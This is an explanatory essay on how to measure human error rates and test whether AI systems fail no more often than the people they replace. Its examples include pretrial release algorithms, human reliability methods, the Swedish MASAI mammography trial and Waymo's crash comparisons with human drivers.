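Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied pretrial release decisions using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear.

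The 15% covers only defendants the judges released, so it isn't the judges' error rate. It leaves out everyone they jailed who would have returned, and each of those jailings was arguably an error too. The released defendants are also a selected group. A judge may have jailed someone with a harmless-looking file because of how they behaved in the courtroom, so jailed defendants could be riskier than released ones with the same file.

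Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the released defendants to predict which of them would fail to appear in court, using their current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. In cases set aside for testing, judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Because these outcomes were known, they were good evidence that judges misjudged some high-risk defendants.

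To compare the algorithm with judges more directly, the researchers used differences in strictness among judges who handle similar mixes of cases. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict one releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it considers riskiest. If 7 of those 10 failed to appear, 11 failures remain among 80 releases, 3 fewer than the strict judge had. The comparison needs no guesses, because the lenient judge released all 90 and the court knows which of them failed to appear. In the real data, the algorithm also chose which additional defendants to jail better than the stricter judges did.

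This method can test only a stricter policy, not what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those outcomes from released defendants with similar files, and their best-known results depend on such estimates. They calculated that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. They also found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, which makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing a different goal.

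Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers should also work in other settings where many people handle similar cases, such as loan applications. Lenders can also approve a few random applicants whom they would normally reject and see who repays. Neither method would work at the waste site, where one person decides at a time and nobody would test the planner's decisions by sending out a truck that the planner had stopped.

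### Calculating an error rate from the task

If there is no usable record of how often people fail at a task, engineers can estimate the rate from the nature of the task. One method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and colleagues developed from the 1960s at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Swain and Guttmann published its standard handbook, for nuclear power plants, in 1983. An analyst divides a job into small steps, such as reading a dial, looks up an error probability for each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results.

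Jeremy Williams introduced a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), in Britain's electricity industry in the mid-1980s. It uses the formula

P = P₀ × Π[(m − 1)a + 1]

P₀ is the standard probability of error for a general type of task. Each condition that makes errors more likely has a maximum multiplier m, and the analyst rates how strongly the condition applies with a number a between 0 and 1. Π means multiplying together the bracketed terms for all the conditions.

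For a task that follows a procedure with some checking, P₀ is 0.003. The multipliers are 11 for shortage of time and 3 for inexperience. An analyst who sets a at 0.4 for time and 0.5 for inexperience gets 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03. Another who sets both at 0.1 gets 0.003 × 2 × 1.2 = 0.0072. An AI system that fails once in 100 tasks fails a third as often as the human in the first estimate, but more often than the human in the second.

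When team members check each other's work, an analyst using THERP must also judge how much one person's failure raises the chance that a colleague fails. For example, if two people each miss a fault 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. If the analyst instead chooses "moderate" dependence, the chance that the second person misses it when the first has is (1 + 6 × 0.01)/7, or about 15%. Both then miss it about 15 times in 10,000, so the team baseline is about 15 times worse.

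Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a third method in 1997 by asking 30 British practitioners to estimate error probabilities whose true values were known. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, but only 38% were within a factor of three. That can be accurate enough to find the weakest step in a procedure, which is much of what engineers use these methods for, but it is far too rough to distinguish an AI planner that makes 2.5 errors per 1,000 from a human who makes 2 or 3.

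### Tests of people who know they are being tested

An operator could instead give the person and the AI system the same test cases. This avoids missing records and unseen outcomes, provided somebody knows the right answers. But people behave differently when someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic counters on hospital soap and gel dispensers, and found about three times as much hand cleaning where staff could see an auditor as where they couldn't. A baseline from the auditor's notes would overstate how often staff normally clean their hands.

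Tests can also make people look worse than they are. Gur and colleagues (2008) compared how the same radiologists read mammograms in the laboratory and in the clinic, and found that they did better in the clinic. The radiologists may have been less careful in the laboratory because their readings there didn't affect patients, and they may have lacked the information and routines they normally use.

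The proportion of faults in a test also affects the comparison. Test designers usually include many more faults than real work contains, because otherwise they would need a huge number of cases. People miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An AI system with a fixed threshold doesn't miss a larger share of faults when they are rare, so a test with many faults would give the human an advantage that disappears in ordinary use.

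The operator can reduce these problems by adding unmarked test cases to normal work, as the waste site did to measure its checker. Staff should know that this happens occasionally but not which cases are planted. But a rare fault has to stay rare during the test, so the measurement is slow.

### Human baselines in AI evaluations

AI developers often report that a model beats humans on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A replacement argument might cite such a result as evidence. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues examined how well researchers had measured the humans. They drew on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to write a checklist covering baseline design, recruitment, the test, analysis and reporting. They applied it to 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the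 large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots.

They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance. Poor documentation is a serious fault by itself, because if a paper doesn't report who the people were, what instructions and tools they had, or how hard they tried, a reader can't tell which of the four baselines the human score represents, if any.

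Small groups are a common weakness, and asking each person more questions doesn't make up for them. Suppose five people each answer a thousand questions and score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 70%, but with only five people, the 95% interval for the wider group's average runs from about 50% to 90%. A model that scores 80% did worse than the best of the five and has not clearly beaten the wider group's average.

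A well-measured human benchmark score supports a replacement argument only if the people tested are representative of those the AI system would replace. A hospital that wants to replace its pharmacists' checks learns little from students who answered drug questions online for a small fee, without a pharmacist's usual software or anyone to ask. It would do better to test a random sample of its own pharmacists on its own prescriptions, with their usual tools and colleagues, and to report how much their results differ.

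## How much testing shows that the AI fails no more often

Suppose the hospital has reliably measured that its pharmacists let a dangerous prescription through once in 10,000 checks. The AI system may have to check tens of thousands of prescriptions before the hospital can claim that the AI fails no more often than the pharmacists.

### Counting decisions without a failure

If the AI's true failure rate is p and its decisions are independent of each other, the chance that it makes n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

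(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule gave the waste site's figure of 30 releases per million trips, based on a record of 100,000 trips without a release. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the AI must check 30,000 prescriptions without a failure.

One failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 checks, and two raise it to about 63,000. The hospital has to choose one of these tests in advance. If it plans for 30,000 checks but extends the test to 47,400 if the AI fails once, an AI that fails exactly as often as the pharmacists will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

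An AI system that makes half as many errors as the pharmacists has only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 30,000 checks without a failure. To give it an 80% chance, the hospital would need to run about 194,000 checks and allow up to 12 failures. An AI that is exactly as good as the pharmacists passes about 5% of the time however long the test is, because passing means showing that the AI is better.

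The 95% usually means that software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It is easy to misread as the chance that this particular AI meets the bound, which also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before testing. As a simplified example, suppose the AI's failure rate is either 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. If the hospital's engineers thought the two equally likely, 30,000 clean checks should make them 95% sure of the lower rate. If they had given the lower rate only a 10% chance, the same checks should make them 68% sure. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that confidence in driverless cars after safe driving likewise depends heavily on the confidence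 that developers could justify beforehand.

### When the baseline is also an estimate

Few hospitals know their pharmacists' failure rate exactly. This one might have recorded 10 failures in 100,000 checks. The best estimate is still 1 in 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18 failures per 100,000.

Testing the AI against the lower end of that interval would be more cautious than necessary and would take over 60,000 checks without a failure. A conditional test compares the two records directly, based on how the total number of failures, treated as fixed, is split between them.

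Suppose the AI checks n prescriptions without a failure. There are then 10 failures in 100,000 + n checks. If the AI and the pharmacists had the same failure rate, each failure would be equally likely to fall on any of those checks, so the chance that all 10 fell on the pharmacists' share would be

[100,000/(100,000 + n)]¹⁰

If the AI had a higher rate than the pharmacists, this chance would be lower still. Setting it to 5% gives

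n = 100,000 × (20^(1/10) − 1) ≈ 34,900

So about 35,000 clean checks are enough, only 5,000 more than with an exact baseline. The gap widens if the AI fails:

| Failures by the AI | Checks needed if the pharmacists' rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 | Checks needed if their record is 10 failures in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 57,300 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 78,000 |

The size of the pharmacists' record matters much more. With 3 failures in 30,000 checks, the estimated rate is the same, but the AI needs about 51,000 clean checks. With 1 failure in 10,000, it needs 190,000. If the pharmacists' record has no failures, no number of clean checks is enough, because two perfect records give no reason to think one rate is lower than the other. A hospital with a short record should therefore put some of its effort into measuring the pharmacists rather than the AI.

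### What the numbers assume

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but software failures often cluster. Salako and Zhao give several reasons in a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Similar inputs can arrive one after another, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions can steadily get worse. In the hospital, for example, a ward might start using a new drug whose label the AI misreads every time.

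Their model adds one number to the failure rate p: the chance c that a failure is followed by another failure. For small p, the number of clean decisions needed is then about

n ≈ 3/[p(1 − c)]

If c is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the hospital needs 300,000 clean checks instead of 30,000. The AI fails just as often overall, but in a tenth as many episodes, so a short test can easily fall between two of them. An AI with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the original 30,000-check test 74% of the time.

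Independence is more plausible when demands on a system are rare and everything resets between them, as with some emergency shutdown systems. Salako and Zhao found that when independence is in doubt, a clean record can in some scenarios support less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is presumably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, while a clean record leaves open the possibility that they do.

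The calculations also assume that the test has the same mix of cases as real work. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are for children, and the AI fails on 1 in 200 of these but only 1 in 20,000 of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. If the hospital leaves children's prescriptions out of the test, the AI has a 22% chance of passing instead of 5%. In real use, half of its failures will be on children's prescriptions.

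Finally, the AI must stay the same during the test and afterwards. If the developer corrects a fault halfway through, the earlier clean checks were of a different system. Submitting new versions until one passes also weakens the test. If ten versions all fail exactly as often as the pharmacists, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the first of these calculations to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that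 distance.

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death. A fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have had a 99% chance of driving that far without one, so the record was almost no evidence of the cars' fatality rate.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it applies only if no one dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, showing this would take about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of success and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the rate were only 5% lower, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test driving alone.

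Testing takes much less driving when the type of failure is more common. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash. But a fleet with fewer crashes doesn't necessarily have fewer deaths, for the same reasons that a lower total failure rate isn't reliable evidence of lower risk.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exact and acknowledged that this was optimistic. Chance has little effect on the estimate, though, because there were 32,719 deaths in the year they used. The choice of baseline matters more. The fatality rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and could keep falling. Excluding impaired drivers from the baseline also makes a large difference. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites a rough estimate by Koopman that unimpaired drivers may cover 200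 million miles between deaths. Showing that an AI system matches that rate would take about 600 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation remains the standard statement of the problem, although much larger fleets have changed what developers can measure. They also noted that researchers could use a non-inferiority test, which needs fewer miles, if people agreed to accept cars slightly worse than human drivers but expected them to be better.

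### Why "no significant difference" is not "no worse"

Finding no statistically significant difference between an old process and a new one doesn't show that the new one is no worse, though organisations often conclude that it does. A small test can miss even a large difference. Suppose people fail on 5 of 200 cases and an AI system fails on 10 of another 200. The AI's observed failure rate is twice as high, but the difference isn't significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the AI being about 1 percentage point better to 6 points worse. Accepting such a result as evidence that the AI is no worse gives organisations a reason to test fewer cases.

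A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the new system is worse by at least some margin. The tester rejects that assumption only if the data are incompatible with it, which usually means that the whole 95% interval for the difference between the two rates, or for their ratio, must lie on the acceptable side of the margin. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the AI here would fail because the interval reaches 6 points. A small test gives a wide interval, which now counts against the organisation that wants to adopt the AI.

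The margin is the largest drop in performance that the tester will accept in return for the new system's benefits, such as lower cost or less work. Statistics can't determine it, so the people who set it have to decide, for instance, how many more missed cancers would be tolerable if radiologists had half as much to read.

They must also set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick one just beyond the end of whatever interval they get, and every system passes. They should specify the measure and say whether the margin applies to a difference or a ratio.

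The margin should be small compared with the baseline, unlike the tolerance in the tender trial. Even a modest margin can add up over several replacements. If each new system is compared only with the previous one and fails 20% more often, the fourth replacement has about twice the original failure rate.

Small margins require a lot of testing when failures are rare. If the AI's failure rate exactly matches that of the hospital's pharmacists and the margin is 20%, the AI would need roughly 1.75 million checks to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the hospital knew the pharmacists' failure rate exactly. The hospital may not be able to run that many checks, but this is a reason to look for other evidence, not to widen the margin until the test becomes feasible.

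### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested replacing much of the second reading with AI support.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to one of two groups after it was taken. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further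 tests unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

The women and the radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did, because the AI's scores were on the screen. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the better readers could not all choose the same group.

The team feared that a single reader might miss more cancers, so it checked the results after about 80,000 women had enrolled. It could have stopped the trial at that point if detection in the AI group had fallen from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. The rate was 6.1, and the trial continued.

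The main measure of failure was the interval cancer rate. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lång and colleagues weighed interval cancers against the reading workload and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. At the rate later found in the control group, that would allow up to about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

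*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the final figures for detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

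| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the margin of 1.20, so the process narrowly passed. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By a rough calculation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 1.20.

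The result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. The data are compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also notes that the reduction isn't statistically significant.

The trial may have needed AI support to reduce interval cancers in order to succeed. Lång and colleagues expected that enrolling 100,000 women would give it at least an 80% chance of success. But if both groups had the same true rate, with about 90 interval cancers in each, the trial would have succeeded only about a quarter of the time. The planned size therefore seems to assume a reduction.

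The evidence on detection is stronger. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, however, because some would never have harmed the woman. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it is most concerning for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers and the control group had 45. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase was in high-grade in situ cancers and none was in the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern but doesn't exclude it.

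Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of about 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of about 355). Because the trial was randomised, the two groups probably had similar numbers of cancers to begin with. The difference of 65 is therefore probably mostly due to cancers not yet found in the control group, some of which may never have needed finding. Screening with AI support detected 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 11, so the improvement looks more certain when measured by sensitivity than by interval cancers. Later screening rounds should show how many of the control group's undetected cancers are eventually found.

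### A result about radiologists with AI

The MASAI trial tested radiologists and AI working together, so its results don't give a failure rate for the AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided whom to recall. If the AI gave a cancer a low score but the radiologist caught it, that counted as a success.

The radiologists also changed how they worked. Lång and colleagues expected them to be more suspicious of images with high scores and less suspicious of the rest, and designed the process to take advantage of this, so automation bias was an intended part of it. They saw no sign that the bias did harm, but warned that radiologists might rely on the AI too much once they came to trust it.

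All but one of the 16 readers had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and the other couldn't read alone in the AI group. All the reading took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and one AI system. A clinic with less experienced radiologists can't assume it would get the same results.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing AI alone. Its 58,344 participants each had their mammograms read by two radiologists and by an AI system. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.04. This result met the study's test of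 non-inferiority.

Even this is not quite a test of AI alone, because a meeting of radiologists reviewed the examinations that the AI flagged. It also measured detected cancers, not interval cancers. Neither study tested removing the radiologists entirely, so a hospital that wanted to do that would need its own evidence.

### Simulation, shadow operation and trials

A trial like MASAI lets the AI affect real patients, so researchers need some evidence of safety before they start. They can get it from simulation, in which the AI works on stored or artificial cases, and from shadow operation, in which it works on live cases alongside the predecessor but nobody acts on its output.

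Simulation is the only one of these methods that can produce rare situations on demand. A developer can run a million near-collisions in a week. But to turn the results into a failure rate, the developer has to multiply how often the AI fails in each type of situation by how often that situation occurs:

failure rate = Σ w × f

Here w is the share of real use that a situation makes up, and f is the AI's failure rate in it. If a situation is three times as common as the developer thinks, it contributes three times as much to the failure rate as the developer estimates. A situation that nobody has thought of contributes nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

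Tests on stored mammograms predicted part of MASAI's result well. According to Lång and colleagues, the same version of the AI had put 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening in the highest-risk group in such tests, and it put 85% there in the trial's interim analysis. The developers had calibrated the AI to give the top score to about a tenth of examinations, but in Sweden only 7% received it. That error did not harm the women, but it could have disrupted staffing plans.

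Stored cases don't show how radiologists will react to the AI, a limitation that *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes for studies on historical data in general. Comparing the AI with radiologists on stored cases can also mislead. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists who were reading test sets, but was about as accurate as radiologists had been when they originally read the cases in routine screening. This fits the earlier finding that radiologists do better in the clinic than in the laboratory.

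Shadow operation tests the AI on the real mix of cases, and the comparison is more sensitive because the predecessor handles the same ones. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists and the AI both check the same 100,000 prescriptions. The pharmacists fail on 10 and the AI on 4, including 3 on which both fail. The shared failures don't help show which is better. That leaves 8 cases, of which only the pharmacists got 7 wrong and only the AI got 1 wrong. If the two were equally good, there would be a 3.5% chance of the AI having at most 1 of the 8 failures. If they had checked different prescriptions and still failed on 10 and 4, the corresponding chance would be 9%, too high for the hospital to rule out luck at the 5% level.

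The weakness of shadow operation is again the selective labels problem, because the hospital sees only the consequences of what the pharmacists did. If they allowed a prescription that the AI would have stopped, the hospital may never learn whether it was dangerous unless somebody investigates. ScreenTrustCAD dealt with this by acting on some of the AI's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists didn't see those results, but any examination the AI scored above a set risk level went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it.

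Shadow operation works less well for driving. If the software would have changed lanes and the human driver didn't, what happens next follows from the driver's choice, so the developer has to simulate what would have happened after the lane change. Shadow operation also can't measure automation bias, because nobody is relying on the AI yet.

| Method | What it can establish before full deployment | What remains unknown |
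|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the AI behaves in rare or dangerous situations that the developer has specified | How often they occur, what the developer left out, and how people will react |
| Shadow operation | How the AI's decisions compare with the predecessor's on the same real cases | What would have followed from the AI's decisions, and how people will rely on them |
| Randomised trial | How the whole process performs, including people's reactions and some actual harm | Very rare failures, results in other settings, and changes over time |

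The methods work best in that order, because the results of each justify the risk of the next. A trial is also slow. MASAI enrolled its first participant in 2021 and had its main result in 2026, and developers may update an AI system several times in five years. The MASAI team plans to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them. This would show how those versions score the images, but not how radiologists would have responded to those scores.

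Even combined, these methods may not be enough for the rarest failures. In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) argue that nobody can prove automated cars are as safe as required before introducing them, because simulations, test tracks and road tests all rest on assumptions. They recommend introducing the cars anyway and monitoring accidents and near misses closely enough to correct faults quickly.

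Junietz and colleagues cite aviation as a precedent. Using data from Airbus, they report that each new generation of airliners had a higher fatal accident rate at first than the aircraft already in service, and the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. There were few of the new aircraft at first, so they barely raised the overall accident rate. They conclude that demanding proof in advance would have held back a technology that saved lives. They may be right, but passengers on the early flights carried a higher risk for the benefit of later ones, and a claim that the new aircraft were no more dangerous would have been false when they entered service. An operator who expects the same pattern from an AI system is making an argument from benefits, and should limit how much it uses the system until the data improve.

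## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven almost as far as the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page the company updates as it reports new crashes, lists 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver in the car. Few AI systems that take over dangerous work from people have this much data from real use.

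The page compares the cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same five areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
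| Airbag opened in the driver's own vehicle (or the Waymo) | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% fewer |
| Anybody reported injured | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |

The comparison counts every crash, whoever caused it. The result for serious injuries rests on a small number of crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

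Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes the figures are 169 and 88, so these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Building a fair human baseline

Waymo's researchers developed the method in a series of peer-reviewed papers. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculated the human crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) compared those rates with Waymo's over its first 7.1 million driverless miles and found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison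 to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

Researchers first have to decide which crashes to count. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report their automated cars' crashes, and until June 2025 this included even the slightest scrapes. Records for human drivers mostly contain crashes that the drivers reported to the police. This mismatch is large enough to reverse the result. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that found 68% fewer crashes, driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes over 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing those two rates directly would make Waymo's crash rate look over 80% higher than that of human drivers.

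Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, which both sets of records cover. It leaves out crashes in which its car was untouched or legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles as involved either.

The human crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless-car company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet exactly as good as human drivers would seem to crash almost twice as often as they do if its rate were compared with 1.9.

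The next step is to match the place, the type of road and the type of vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues counted only passenger vehicles in the counties where driverless taxis operated, and excluded freeways. Waymo now also weights the human rate by where in each city its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.4. If a robotaxi fleet does half its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4. A fleet with a rate of 3 is 25% worse than the citywide rate but 25% better than the fair benchmark.

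The researchers then add an estimate of unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human injury-crash rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is far larger for crashes that only damage property. Scanlon and colleagues used two estimates of the unreported share, 60% and 84%, which multiply the recorded rate by 2.5 and 6.25. A comparison of minor crashes therefore depends heavily on which estimate the researcher uses. Waymo does not correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers a little.

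Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with the same kind of conditional method used to compare the pharmacists' record with the AI's. Because human drivers cover billions of miles, almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller numbers. The intervals account only for chance, not for the possibility that the 32% estimate is wrong. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit each of its cities.

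### Too few miles for a claim about deaths

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it considers its mileage too low to produce a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference would be significant only if Waymo's cars had been in at most one. Even if their true rate were 80% below the human rate, the chance of a result that low would be only about two in three.

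*Data*, a news report from the Arizona site tucson.com, describes a federal crash report from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by a passing car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash.

The gap could close soon. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the company added about 100 million in six months. At that pace, another year would probably be enough to close it if the true reduction is close to 80%. For the comparison with human drivers, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated fatal crash rates for the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks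 for automated driving system assessment*.

Until then, the serious-injury result is the best available evidence about deaths. It includes deaths, so a fleet could not improve its result by replacing serious injuries with deaths. But with so few crashes, it is weak evidence about the ratio of deaths to serious injuries.

### Checks from outside Waymo

Waymo's employees wrote the main studies, which is a reason for caution. The company responds that the papers were peer reviewed and that anyone can download the crash list, mileage and benchmarks and repeat the calculation. Repeating it would catch an arithmetic mistake but not a bad choice of benchmark, so a study based on different choices is more informative.

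Teoh and colleagues did this for the insurers' institute by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, rather than estimating how many crashes people hide. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its doors. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. The 68% reduction (95% interval 60% to 75%) is based on the 64 of these crashes that involved driverless Waymos. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%.

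This approach depends on judgement, so the paper compares its answers with signs of police involvement in the reports. It found such signs in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses", and concludes that its count was, if anything, too high. The percentages don't quite support that. Applied to the number of crashes in each category, they give about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 counted as reportable. Police may respond to a minor robotaxi crash that they would ignore if it involved an ordinary car, so 180 could also be too high. But adding an eighth to Waymo's count would still leave its rate about 64% below the human rate. The two rates would be equal only if 203 of Waymo's 372 crashes were reportable, three times as many as the paper found.

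The two sets of results agree less well in detail. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography presumably explains much of the rest, because the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its taxis work. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, but it also gives the company a better result. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, against about 75% by the institute's figures. The reduction is large either way, but its exact size depends on which streets the benchmark covers and how it weights them.

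More data have also settled a doubt about Austin, where the institute found that driverless cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The institute also found 19% more crashes with cyclists than human drivers had. That result was similarly uncertain, because it was based on only three crashes and its interval ran from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo now reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

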